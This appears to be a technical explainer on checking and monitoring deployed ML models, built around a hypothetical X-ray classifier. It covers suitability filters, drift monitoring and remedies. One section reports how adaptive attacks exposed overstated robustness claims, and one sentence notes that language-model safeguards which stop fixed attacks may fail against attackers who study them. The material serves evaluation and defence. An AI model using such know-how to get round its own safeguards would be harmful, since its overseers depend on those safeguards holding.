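For the X-ray classifier, suppose the estimated accuracy is 97.1% on 10,000 test scans and 96.6% on 2,000 scans from the hospital, with a margin of 2 percentage points. The lowest acceptable value is then 95.1%, and the hospital's estimate is about 1.5 points above it. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.24 points. The hospital's estimate is therefore about six standard errors above the limit. The test requires only about 1.7, so the result is "suitable". With only 50 hospital scans, the standard error would be about 1.4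 points and the result would be "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells, with a margin of zero and a significance level of 5%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of cases in which the filter output "suitable" although accuracy had fallen, was 1.8% for satellite images from shifted conditions and 3.1% for shifted cell images. The second figure is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval extends to about 12%. The filter never output "suitable" when accuracy on satellite images had fallen by more than 3%.

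This last result covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but the experiments are not independent. They combine 46 user samples with three trained models and many ways of dividing the provider's data, so a perfect record is weaker evidence here than it would be over 8,400 separate hospitals. The filter also sometimes returned "inconclusive" even when accuracy was up to 3% better on the user's data than on the test set.

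The filter relies on its probabilities being well calibrated on the user's data, so that their average matches the classifier's actual accuracy there. Calibration on the provider's data doesn't ensure this. Suppose the filter gives portable scans an average probability of 95%, but the classifier is right about only 80% of them. In the provider's test set, where 5% of scans are portable, slightly low estimates for routine scans can offset this error, making the overall estimate of 97.1% exactly right. If 30% of the hospital's scans are portable, the same estimates produce the 96.6% in the example above, but the true accuracy is 92.6%. The filter outputs "suitable" although accuracy has fallen by 4.5 points, more than twice the margin.

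Pouget and colleagues recognise this danger and propose to correct the margin:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{user}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy in that population. In the example, $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ is zero and $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ is about 4 points, so the corrected margin is about −2 points. The hospital's estimated accuracy would now have to exceed the provider's by 2 points, and the answer becomes "inconclusive". But measuring $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ requires confirmed findings from the hospital. With those, the hospital can measure the classifier's accuracy directly, although a small labelled sample might still help to correct later checks without labels. The experiments used no such correction.

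If the hospital's cases all belong to groups that occur in the provider's data, the provider can calibrate the filter separately for each group. This would help with the portable scans if they come from similar scanners and patients. It would not help if the hospital's radiologists used a stricter definition of pneumonia, which can't be detected from unlabelled scans. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift and exclude label shift, such as a seasonal rise in pneumonia. They also assume that both parties supply representative data, so a hospital that submits only its clearest scans will learn little about the rest.

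### Does the claim survive attackers who adapt?

A provider who reports that the classifier withstood an attack has tested it against that attack only. Someone who knows how the defence works may find a better one. A failed search also doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the same classifier and the same limit on changes,

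$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If a provider can certify correct answers for 60% of test scans, and the strongest attack it tried leaves 75% correct, the true figure lies between the two. Better attacks can narrow this range from above, and better proofs from below. A provider who reports only the 75% gives the most favourable figure the evidence allows.

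Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracy reported for several published defences was much too high. For one defence, the reported figure was 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptation of one of the four reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack therefore corrected most of the error, but its estimate was still more than twice the final figure.

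This defence was unusual on the leaderboard. Additional attacks lowered the results of the three highest-ranked models in the same test by at most 0.06 percentage points, so the standard test appears to have been accurate for most of the listed models, though future attacks could still lower their scores. The standard test also produced one sign that this defence's robustness was exaggerated, because an attack that could only query the model did much better than attacks with full access to its internal workings. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this pattern suggests that the defence was obstructing particular attacks without making the model robust. Croce and colleagues now flag a model when the query-only attack lowers its score by more than 0.2 points beyond the others.

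They also exclude certain kinds of classifier, such as those with random steps, because standard attacks can fail against such classifiers for reasons unrelated to robustness. The smoothed X-ray classifier adds random noise, so it would not qualify. Its certificates remain valid under their own assumptions, but the provider would need a separate attack test designed for it. A useful report of such a test states what the attackers knew, how large a change they could make, how much effort they put in and whether they designed the attack for this defence.

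The same caution applies when re-evaluating safeguards for language models, because a safeguard that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

Even a thorough adaptive test covers only the changes its threat model permits. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, because small pixel changes and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats. An attacker with access to the hospital's image archive could replace a scan with another patient's, and no test of small pixel changes would measure the classifier's resistance to this substitution.

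## Monitoring the assumptions and the error rate in operation

A check before release covers only the conditions in the hospital at that time. The patients, scanners and definitions of the findings may change afterwards, so someone has to keep checking for as long as the classifier is in use. The hospital can monitor the classifier's inputs, which are available immediately, or its error rate, which can be measured only after someone confirms the findings.

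### Changed inputs and increased errors

An input monitor compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ. For the X-ray classifier, the simplest such monitor counts portable scans. On a day with 100 scans, the hospital expects about 5 to be portable, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 11. If an epidemic raises the share to 30%, the scanner records will show it within a day, perhaps weeks before doctors have confirmed enough diagnoses to measure the error rate.

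The alarm shows only that the data changed. If the share of portable scans fell from 5% to zero, a monitor that detects any change would raise the same alarm, although the error rate would fall from 2.9% to 2%. Failing to raise an alarm when the error rate rises is a more serious mistake, because no monitor of the images can detect the extra errors caused by a stricter definition of pneumonia.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should depend on whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it raises a chosen measure of error, the risk, by more than a set tolerance. They call other shifts benign. In their experiments, the appearance of a shift was a poor guide to its harm. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits with motion blur, with a zigzag line across them,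 or moved from their usual position. The moved digits look the least altered to a person, but moving them was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. For photographs, only the densest of three levels of fog consistently lowered the coverage of prediction sets by more than 5 percentage points.

Giving a change detector access to true labels does not enable it to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that a sequence of cases is not exchangeable. They scored each case by how well its true label fitted the model's prediction, so the method had access to the model's mistakes. It still behaved similarly under slow benign drift and slow harmful drift. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, the evidence did not grow, because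 the cases were exchangeable with one another and the method had no earlier cases to compare them with.

Input monitoring is still worth doing, and it takes little effort. A hospital that knows the error rate for each kind of scan can calculate the expected error rate for a new mix of scans, such as the 7.4% calculated earlier. It needs confirmed findings to check whether the rates for each kind of scan still hold.

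### A sequential test of the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the risk directly. For the X-ray classifier, their procedure has four steps.

1. The hospital chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm. It divides $\delta$ into two parts, $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$.
2. From the provider's test results it computes an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate. The probability that $U$ is below the true rate is at most $\delta_S$.
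3. After each newly confirmed finding, or each batch of them, it computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began. The probability that this bound is above the true average at any time $t$ is at most $\delta_T$.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as

$$L_t > U + \epsilon.$$

If the true average has never exceeded the original error rate by more than $\epsilon$, an alarm is possible only if $U$ is too low or some $L_t$ is too high. The probability that either happens is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T = \delta$. The proof requires a bounded measure of error and independent cases. The new cases don't have to come from a single distribution, so the guarantee on false alarms also holds while the data drift.

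### How long the hospital would wait

Suppose the original error rate is known to be exactly 2.9% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, so the limit is 4.9%. The epidemic has raised the true error rate to 7.4%, which is 2.5 points above the limit. If the hospital looks at the results once, after $n$ labelled scans, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound that lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

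below the measured error rate. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives $n \approx 2{,}400$. At 50 confirmed findings a day, the hospital would need 48 days.

Even with 2,400 scans, the hospital gets an alarm only if the measured error rate is at least 7.4%, and chance will make it lower about half the time. For a 95% probability of an alarm, the hospital needs about 4,400 scans, or 88 days. If the error rate rises only to 5.9%, 1 point above the limit, the calculation that gave 2,400 scans gives about 15,000, or 300 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise concludes that the expected delay of its own method varies inversely with the increase in error.

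Hoeffding's inequality requires so many scans partly because it allows for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for a quantity between 0 and 1. Errors that occur 7.4% of the time have a variance of only 0.069. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance and would require about 740 scans, or 15 days, if the variance were known. A real monitor has to estimate the variance, so it needs somewhat more scans. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, monitors using bounds that adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and after fewer cases than monitors using the Hoeffding bound.

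### Why repeated looks need other bounds

A hospital will probably check the error rate every day or every week rather than once after 48 days, but the 95% confidence level applies only to a single check planned in advance. Suppose the error rate is exactly at the limit and the hospital tests each week's scans separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is then $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or about 93%. If the hospital instead pools all the results so far, successive tests overlap and false alarms accumulate more slowly, but an ordinary 95% bound will still produce one if the checks continue for long enough. The suitability filter described earlier has the same problem because its test was designed for one decision.

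One solution is to divide the permitted 5% among all future looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider giving look number $i$ the share $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, because these shares never add up to more than 1, however long the monitoring lasts. With daily looks and Hoeffding's inequality, the wait in the example grows from 48 days to about 230. Most of this increase is unnecessary, because the correction treats each look as a fresh opportunity for error even though each day's pooled result is almost the same as the day before's.

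### Testing by betting

A more efficient test treats the evidence as money in a game. A bettor begins with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each finding is confirmed, against the claim that the error rate is at most 4.9%. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the classifier was wrong about scan $i$ and 0 if it was right. After $t$ scans the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - 0.049)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier results but not on $z_i$. It must also be small enough to keep the wealth from becoming negative. If the claim is true, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so no betting strategy can expect to gain.

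The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the claim is true, the probability of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks. If the probability were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected wealth above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, which is impossible in a game that offers no expected gain. This is Ville's inequality, and for a general false-alarm probability $\delta$ the threshold is $1/\delta$.

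If the true error rate is 7.4%, the best constant bet is about 0.54. Each wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 1.51 and each right answer by 0.974. An average day with 50 labelled scans has 3.7 errors and increases the wealth by about a third. At that rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 510 scans, or 10 days. The bettor doesn't know the new error rate in advance, so it needs extra scans to learn a good bet from the results.

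Uncertainty about the original error rate also adds to the delay. With 10,000 test scans and half of the 5% allocated to the baseline, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 4.3% on the original rate, while an exact bound for counts of errors gives about 3.25%. The table gives approximate waiting times when the true error rate is 7.4% from the start of monitoring.

| Test | Original error rate | Labelled scans | Days |
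|---|---|---|---|
| One look, Hoeffding | Known to be 2.9% | 2,400 | 48 |
| One look, Bernstein | Known to be 2.9% | 740 | 15 |
| Daily looks, Hoeffding with divided 5% | Known to be 2.9% | 11,500 | 230 |
| Betting with the best bet | Known to be 2.9% | 510 | 10 |
| Betting with the best bet | At most 3.25%, from exact bound | 890 | 18 |
| Betting with the best bet | At most 4.3%, from Hoeffding | 3,500 | 70 |

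The last two rows use the same scans and the same betting method, so the difference between 18 and 70 days comes entirely from how the hospital calculates the upper bound on an error rate the provider measured before the sale.

### Shifts that begin late

All these waiting times assume that the error rate was high from the first day. In practice, a shift may begin after a long period with few errors, which keeps the running average low. Suppose the classifier errs on 2.9% of scans for 200 days and on 7.4% from then on. The average since the first day doesn't pass 4.9% until 160 days after the change, even before the hospital allows for uncertainty.

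Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers the average time to the first false alarm, which is at least $1/\delta$ days if each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$ and a new one starts every day. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days, a test must raise its alarm at a wealth of 1,000 instead of 20, and detecting the 7.4% then takes about 24 days from the shift instead of 10.

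Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use betting to monitor the current risk instead of the running average. Their test checks whether the expected error has stayed within a fixed limit at every step. The distribution may change in any way, and the cases need not be independent. They choose each bet from the average and variance of past errors, and bet nothing if that average is below the limit. In theory, the test takes less time to detect a larger violation and more time to detect a shift that begins later, because the earlier good results still count. Using only a window of recent results reduces this delay, but Timans and colleagues warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

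They ran three kinds of experiment, each with a limit of 10% on both the risk and the probability of a false alarm:

- For outlier detection, they added a growing share of photographs of house numbers to a stream of ordinary object photographs.
- For satellite images of buildings and land use, they trained a classifier on the first 11 years of data and monitored the coverage of its prediction sets over the last five.
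- For a ship's gas turbine, they trained a model on data from a healthy compressor and monitored it on about 12,000 recordings as the compressor wore out.

An alarm that went off as soon as the running average of the errors passed 10% reacted quickly, but it raised too many false alarms in the outlier experiment and reacted too early on some of the satellite data. The betting test controlled false alarms but took longer to react. On the satellite images, it had the shortest delays of the methods that controlled false alarms. The guarantee applies separately to each model setting that the user monitors, so it doesn't limit the probability that at least one of many settings raises a false alarm.

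### Where the labels come from

Timans and colleagues assume that the true label arrives after every decision, but in a hospital some findings take weeks to confirm and others are never confirmed. If findings arrive two weeks late, every waiting time above grows by two weeks. Labelling only some of the scans is acceptable if the hospital chooses them at random, but doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients who are seriously ill. If half of the confirmed findings came from portable scans, the measured error rate would be $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%$, even if the hospital's overall mix and error rate were unchanged. A monitor could then correctly detect that the error rate among labelled scans was above the limit, but the hospital would be wrong to conclude the same about all its scans.

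Random sampling is expensive because it requires doctors to confirm findings that they would not otherwise check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by adding unlabelled cases. A second model supplies a synthetic label for each case, and a small sample with true labels corrects its mistakes:

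$$\text{estimated error} = \hat e_{\text{unlabelled}}^{\,\text{synthetic}} + \big(\hat e_{\text{labelled}}^{\,\text{true}} - \hat e_{\text{labelled}}^{\,\text{synthetic}}\big).$$

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 5.5% of 750 unlabelled scans. Among 50 labelled scans, it disagrees with the second model on 6% and with the confirmed finding on 8%. Disagreement with the second model therefore understates the error rate by 2 percentage points, and adding these to 5.5% gives a corrected estimate of 7.5%.

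The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the second model is, because that model's mistakes have the same expected effect on both samples and cancel out. The cancellation requires the labelled and unlabelled scans to come from the same distribution, so the method doesn't correct for doctors confirming only the serious cases. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, and Zhang and colleagues limit this by adjusting the weight given to the synthetic labels. They then use the estimates in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the bound on false alarms still holds.

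At each step of the experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, noise was gradually added to photographs, and the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no true labels, originally designed for models that keep adapting after release, raised no alarm during the experiment.

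The second experiment monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with unlabelled data and step 530 without it. Better synthetic labels shortened the average time to an alarm, from 509 steps when a 3-billion-parameter language model supplied them to 450 steps with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

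The delay after the limit was passed fell from about 200 steps to 160 in the first experiment and from about 250 to 220 in the second, a modest improvement given that the monitor had 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one. In a separate check on the question-answering task, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. The main experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a hospital, and lowering it would lengthen the delays.

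Zhang and colleagues explain that the monitor without labels can't offer the same guarantee because it relies on an assumption about how well the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. A shift may break that assumption, and nobody can check it without true labels from after the shift.

### Certificates rechecked in use

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. In the betting example, the monitor would typically raise no alarm for the first ten days, although the error rate was already 7.4%. A user who wants positive evidence of safety has to reverse the test and bet against the claim that the risk is too high.

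*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) does this for robots. Before each movement, a controller predicts how far the robot will be from an unsafe state and keeps a margin in case the prediction is too optimistic. A smaller margin lets the robot move more directly, but the prediction error is more likely to exceed it. Trakas and colleagues call a margin certified when a test has rejected the claim that the probability of the error exceeding it was always at or above a chosen level. This certificate is a statistical result about a risk, unlike the certificates for single images discussed earlier.

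Suppose the chosen level is 5%. Each success, meaning a step on which the margin is large enough, multiplies the evidence by 1.025, and each failure multiplies it by 0.525 (the method allows other stakes). Reaching 95% confidence requires evidence of 20, which takes 122 successes in a row, and one failure cancels the evidence from about 26 successes.

The certificate shows only that the risk was below 5% at some moment during the test. It doesn't identify the moment, and the risk may have risen since. The controller therefore adds an upper bound on the drift, meaning the largest possible increase in risk between any moment of the test and now. If the highest acceptable risk is 8%, the rule is

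$$5\% + \text{drift bound} \le 8\%,$$

so the controller may use the certificate only while the bounded drift is at most 3 percentage points. It rechecks this before every movement. If the drift bound is too large, it looks for another certified margin and otherwise uses a large fallback margin known to be safe. An unused certificate isn't deleted, because it becomes usable again if conditions return to what they were. The system also starts new tests at regular intervals, so that it can obtain more recent certificates.

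Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze with a risk limit of 30%. Their method never exceeded the limit at any step in any run. Two competing methods, which control only the average over time, exceeded it at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. The robot needed 54.4 seconds on average with the fallback margin alone and 51.3 seconds with the least cautious version of their method in the same setting. With cruder drift bounds in that setting, the certificates were rarely usable and saved almost no time.

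The hard part is justifying the drift bound. For the robot, it comes from the geometry of the obstacles, the equations of motion and an assumed limit on how fast the disturbances can change. A hospital could instead derive it from the mix of scans. Suppose a test had shown an error rate below 5% during a period when 5% of scans were portable. Each further point of portable scans adds 0.18 points of error, so the hospital could rely on the result until the portable share reached about 22%, where the drift would be 3 points. At 30%, the drift would be 4.5 points and the result would no longer be usable, even though the true error rate of 7.4% would still be below 8%. This bound again assumes that the error rate for each kind of scan stays the same.

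### Pairing assumptions with measurements

An organisation can plan its monitoring by assigning at least one measurement to each assumption behind the release decision. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It lists six assumptions from earlier stages of development but does not present the list as complete. The right-hand column of the table applies this idea to the X-ray classifier.

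| Assumption before release | Measurement in operation | For the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial has an observed outcome | A range that allows for the unresolved outcomes | Count scans without a confirmed finding |
| Results from the pilot describe the whole fleet | Differences between stages and between sites | Compare error rates across the hospital's sites |
| Safety distances rest on fixed values for reaction time and braking | The required distance, recalculated from current values | Compare scanner noise with the level assumed in the certificate |
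| Conditions at the site stay as agreed | Regular checks against an acceptable range | Check scanner settings and diagnostic definitions |
| The tested mix of cases describes operation | The difference between the two mixes | Track the share of portable scans |
| Meeting the release criteria settles the question | The remaining distance to each criterion | Track the gap between the error bound and the limit |

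Yang and colleagues invented their numerical examples and report no trial of these measurements in a working organisation. Some of the examples still show how a check can go wrong when its reference value is out of date. In one, a robot has to stay at least 1.90 metres from people, given its original reaction time and brakes. Later its brakes weaken, it reacts more slowly and its sensors become less precise, so the required distance grows to 2.86 metres. If the robot is then 2.0 metres from someone, it passes the original check but is 0.86 metres too close.

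Yang and colleagues measure a change in the mix of cases by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each type's share. For the rise from 5% to 30% portable scans, the distance is 0.25. They stress that it doesn't measure risk, because performance stays the same if the affected types are equally easy. In their example, a shift with a distance of 0.20 lowers a robot's overall success rate from 96.2% to 94.25%, below the required 95%, although its success rate on each type of task is unchanged. A monitor that checked only sensor statistics might miss such a shift.

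The range for unresolved outcomes applies directly to a hospital with missing diagnoses. If $k$ of $n$ cases are known errors and $m$ have no confirmed outcome, the share of errors in the sample lies between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+m}{n}.$$

Suppose the hospital selects 500 scans at random, finds 20 errors and can't determine whether another 15 findings are correct. The error rate in this sample is between 4% and 7%, so it could be above or below the limit of 4.9%. More precise statistics on the other 485 scans would not settle the question. The hospital would have to find out the correct diagnoses for the 15 unconfirmed scans.

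## Deciding when to act and choosing a remedy

A hospital that receives an alarm still has to decide what to do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect that the vehicle is slowing down less quickly than it should, but it provides no basis for choosing between braking earlier, driving only in less hazardous conditions and not driving at all.

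The hospital can make many of these choices in advance. How specific its plans can be depends on what it already knows about the deviation, the difference between the classifier's performance in use and the performance the provider claimed.

### Scheduled, foreseeable and unforeseen deviations

Some deviations have a known starting date. Suppose that on 1 March the hospital will take a fixed X-ray machine out of service and use portable scanners for its patients until a replacement arrives. The share of portable scans will rise from 5% to 30%. If the error rate for each kind of scan stays the same, the overall error rate will rise from 2.9% to 7.4%. At 200 scans a day, this rise of 4.5 percentage points means

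$$200 \times 0.045 = 9$$

extra errors a day. A monitor that needs 48 days to raise an alarm would allow about 430 of them, and even the 10-day test described earlier would allow about 90. The hospital can avoid them, because it can calculate the 7.4% in February from the two known error rates and arrange for radiologists to read the portable scans from the first day. A monitor of the error rate can't give such early warning, since its evidence consists of scans that the classifier has already misread.

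If the test data included no scans from the replacement machine's make, the classifier's error rate on the new machine is unknown. The provider can estimate it by running the classifier on scans from another hospital that already uses that make. With an error rate near 20%, 400 scans with confirmed findings would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Installing the classifier is a scheduled change too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that performance may change when a model moves from research data to live records, because the inputs may be coded differently or arrive at different times.

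Tests before a scheduled change should include the most demanding conditions of use. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz, Betz et al., 2022) describes the software that a team from the Technical University of Munich used to race a driverless car in Indianapolis and Las Vegas. One test day in Indianapolis began with new turbocharger settings for all the cars. Nobody noticed a problem at low speeds, but at around 60 metres per second (216 km/h) the throttle command began to swing between 40% and 60%. Then the satellite position signal dropped out for several cycles. When it returned, the software abruptly corrected its estimate of the car's position and steered harder, and the car spun through 360 degrees. The team attributes the spin to the two faults together, and a low-speed test of the new settings would not have revealed the throttle fault.

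Other deviations are foreseeable but have no date. The hospital knows that an epidemic will fill its wards at some point, so it can decide in advance what will trigger a response and what the response will be. With a limit of 4.9% on the error rate, the critical share of portable scans is

$$\frac{4.9\% - 2\%}{20\% - 2\%} \approx 16\%,$$

or about 32 of 200 scans. On an ordinary day about 10 scans are portable, and at the height of the epidemic about 60 would be. A trigger at 33 would therefore almost never go off by chance on an ordinary day, and it would almost certainly go off on the first day with a 30% share. The written plan should also name the radiologists who take over and the person who can call them in, since an epidemic is a bad time to negotiate a rota.

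The hospital can't write a specific plan for a deviation nobody has imagined. Leahy and colleagues call such events "unknown unknowns" and point out that designers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about. The hospital therefore needs a general fallback that works whatever the cause, such as switching the classifier off and having radiologists read every scan, as they did before the hospital bought it. This requires enough radiologists who are still used to working without the classifier.

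A general fallback can be tested without knowing what will go wrong. The Munich software planned an emergency stop alongside every normal path. In simulation, the team switched off one software module in random situations and checked that the remaining modules could still bring the car to a safe stop. This test covers any fault that stops a module, including faults nobody has thought of. It does not cover a module that keeps running but produces wrong results, which is how a classifier usually fails.

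### How much deviation to tolerate

The tolerance is the largest deviation that the hospital accepts before someone must act. It should follow from the cost of errors and the cost of doing without the classifier. Let $b$ be the radiologists' time that the classifier saves per scan, and $c$ the time that the hospital would be willing to spend to prevent one error. If radiologists working alone err at a rate $e_{\text{alone}}$, the classifier is worth using as long as

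$$(e - e_{\text{alone}})\,c < b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < e_{\text{alone}} + \frac{b}{c}.$$

Suppose the classifier saves 4 minutes per scan, the hospital would spend 200 minutes to prevent an error, and radiologists alone err on 2.9% of scans of either kind. The limit is then 2.9% + 4/200 = 4.9%, where 4/200 is the tolerance of 2 percentage points used earlier. If the hospital would spend 800 minutes to prevent an error, the limit falls to 3.4%. If the hospital would spend 200 minutes but radiologists err on 5% of scans, the limit rises to 7%, and the 7.4% error rate during the epidemic is only slightly too high.

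The result therefore depends on a judgment about how bad an error is and on the radiologists' own error rate, which the hospital may never have measured. Missing a pneumonia is usually worse than suspecting one in a healthy patient, so a hospital with enough data should set separate limits for the two kinds of error.

An average can hide a deviation far outside the tolerance. On portable scans, the classifier errs 17.1 percentage points more often than the radiologists. At 200 minutes per error, the additional errors lose about 34 minutes per scan, while using the classifier saves only 4. By this calculation, radiologists should have read the portable scans from the beginning. The hospital did not notice because those scans were only 5% of the total and the overall error rate stayed within the limit.

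### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The strongest reason for acting early is that the usual standard of proof ignores costs. Suppose the hospital suspects that the error rate has risen to 7.4% and gives this a probability $p$, the alternative being that it is still 2.9%. Switching the classifier off costs $b$ per scan in either case. Leaving it on costs an expected $p \times c \times 0.045$ in extra errors. Switching it off is therefore the better choice if

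$$p > \frac{b}{0.045\,c} = \frac{4}{0.045 \times 200} \approx 44\%.$$

If the hospital would spend 800 minutes to prevent an error, 11% is enough. A hospital that waits for an alarm from a test with a 5% limit on false alarms may keep using the classifier long after stopping would be the better choice.

However, the calculation assumes the hospital can start and stop the response from one scan to the next. Many responses require a lot of work up front. Retraining the model means collecting data, repeating the tests and certifying the new weights, and this work is wasted if the alarm was false. When there is little data, chance makes false alarms common. With 50 confirmed findings a day and a true error rate of 2.9%, there is about an even chance that the measured rate will exceed 4.9% in at least one week of the year. A hospital that ordered retraining after any such week would often do so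 unnecessarily.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) designed the monitor in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* to limit false alarms, because retraining a large model unnecessarily is expensive. They concede that the monitor may be too slow where detecting a problem late does much more harm than a false alarm, and suggest a weaker limit on false alarms for such uses.

The hospital can require less evidence for steps that it can reverse the next day than for expensive ones. The betting test described earlier makes this easy, because the hospital can set several thresholds for the same running total of wealth. A threshold of 5 limits the probability of a false alarm to 20%, and a threshold of 20 limits it to 5%. At an error rate of 7.4%, the best constant bet reaches the lower threshold in about 5.5 days and the higher one in about 10. If radiologists take over the portable scans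 at the lower threshold instead of the higher one, the hospital avoids about 40 extra errors. It can wait for the higher threshold before deciding whether to retrain the model.

Acting early can also make it harder to learn whether action was needed. If the hospital switches the classifier off completely, it learns nothing more about the error rate and can't tell whether the alarm was false. It can instead keep the classifier running in the background, hide its answers from the doctors and compare them with the confirmed findings.

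### What each remedy assumes

A remedy restores one assumption and usually introduces another. The table compares eight of them.

| Remedy | Assumption it restores | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass uncertain cases to people | The classifier answers only cases that it usually gets right | Low confidence still identifies likely errors, and people have time for these cases |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Cases resemble those in the test | Staff or software can recognise the excluded cases |
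| Recalibrate | Calibration cases are exchangeable with new ones | Conditions stay as they were when the hospital collected the new calibration cases |
| Reweight old cases | The mix of old cases matches the present mix | Each kind of case is as difficult as before |
| Retrain | The training data resemble present cases | The new labels are correct, and use of the model has not distorted them |
| Adapt automatically | The model's parameters suit the new inputs | A measure that needs no labels, such as confidence, is a good guide to accuracy |
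| Roll back | The hospital runs a version that someone tested | The old version suits present cases |
| Withdraw | None, because the claim lapses | People or another system can do the work at least as well |

Narrowing the domain works well in the example because anyone can recognise a portable scan. If radiologists take over these scans during the epidemic, the overall error rate is

$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.30 \times 2.9\% \approx 2.3\%,$$

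which is lower than the rate for the classifier alone (7.4%) or for radiologists alone (2.9%). It takes 240 minutes of their time a day, while withdrawing the classifier completely would take 800. Withdrawal is better when nobody knows which cases are affected.

The hospital could instead hand off every scan for which the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold such as 70%. It can do this without knowing what caused the shift, but the method fails if the shift makes the classifier confidently wrong. The hospital would then hand off scans that the classifier reads well and keep some that it misreads.

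Recalibration changes the prediction sets but not the classifier's top-ranked answers. If the hospital recalculates the threshold from recent scans with confirmed findings, average coverage returns to 90%. Coverage of portable scans can still be poor even when the average is 90%, as it was with the original threshold.

Reweighting avoids the need for new diagnoses if the old data contain enough of the cases that have become common. To represent a 30% share of portable scans with data in which they make up 5%, the hospital gives each portable scan a weight of 30/5 = 6 and each routine scan a weight of 70/95, or about 0.74. The price is more noise. By a standard approximation, 1,000 scans with these weights are only as informative as

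$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 6^2 + 950 \times 0.74^2} \approx 430$$

unweighted ones. The weights also do nothing about a new scanner whose images are harder to read than any in the old data.

Rolling back to the previous version is quick and is the obvious remedy if the deviation began with an update. If the patients have changed, the previous version will probably do no better. When rolling back, the hospital has to restore the old thresholds and image processing along with the old weights, or it will be running an untested combination.

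### When retraining helps and when it does harm

Retraining is the usual long-term remedy, and there is evidence that it helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* evaluated a model that uses triage records to predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model was first trained on data from 2016 and 2017, then made predictions for 2018 to 2023. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so the more frequent schedule brought no further benefit.

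How much this model needed retraining depends on the measure. Even without retraining, its average AUROC over the six years was higher than the 0.860 it had reached on the training data. But its average daily bed error, which matters to someone planning how many beds to keep free, rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the training data, which makes the model look better than it was, but that can hardly explain the whole increase. Performance declined on both measures, mainly between 2020 and 2022, so a hospital that tracked the AUROC over time could have noticed the decline, even though the six-year average doesn't show it.

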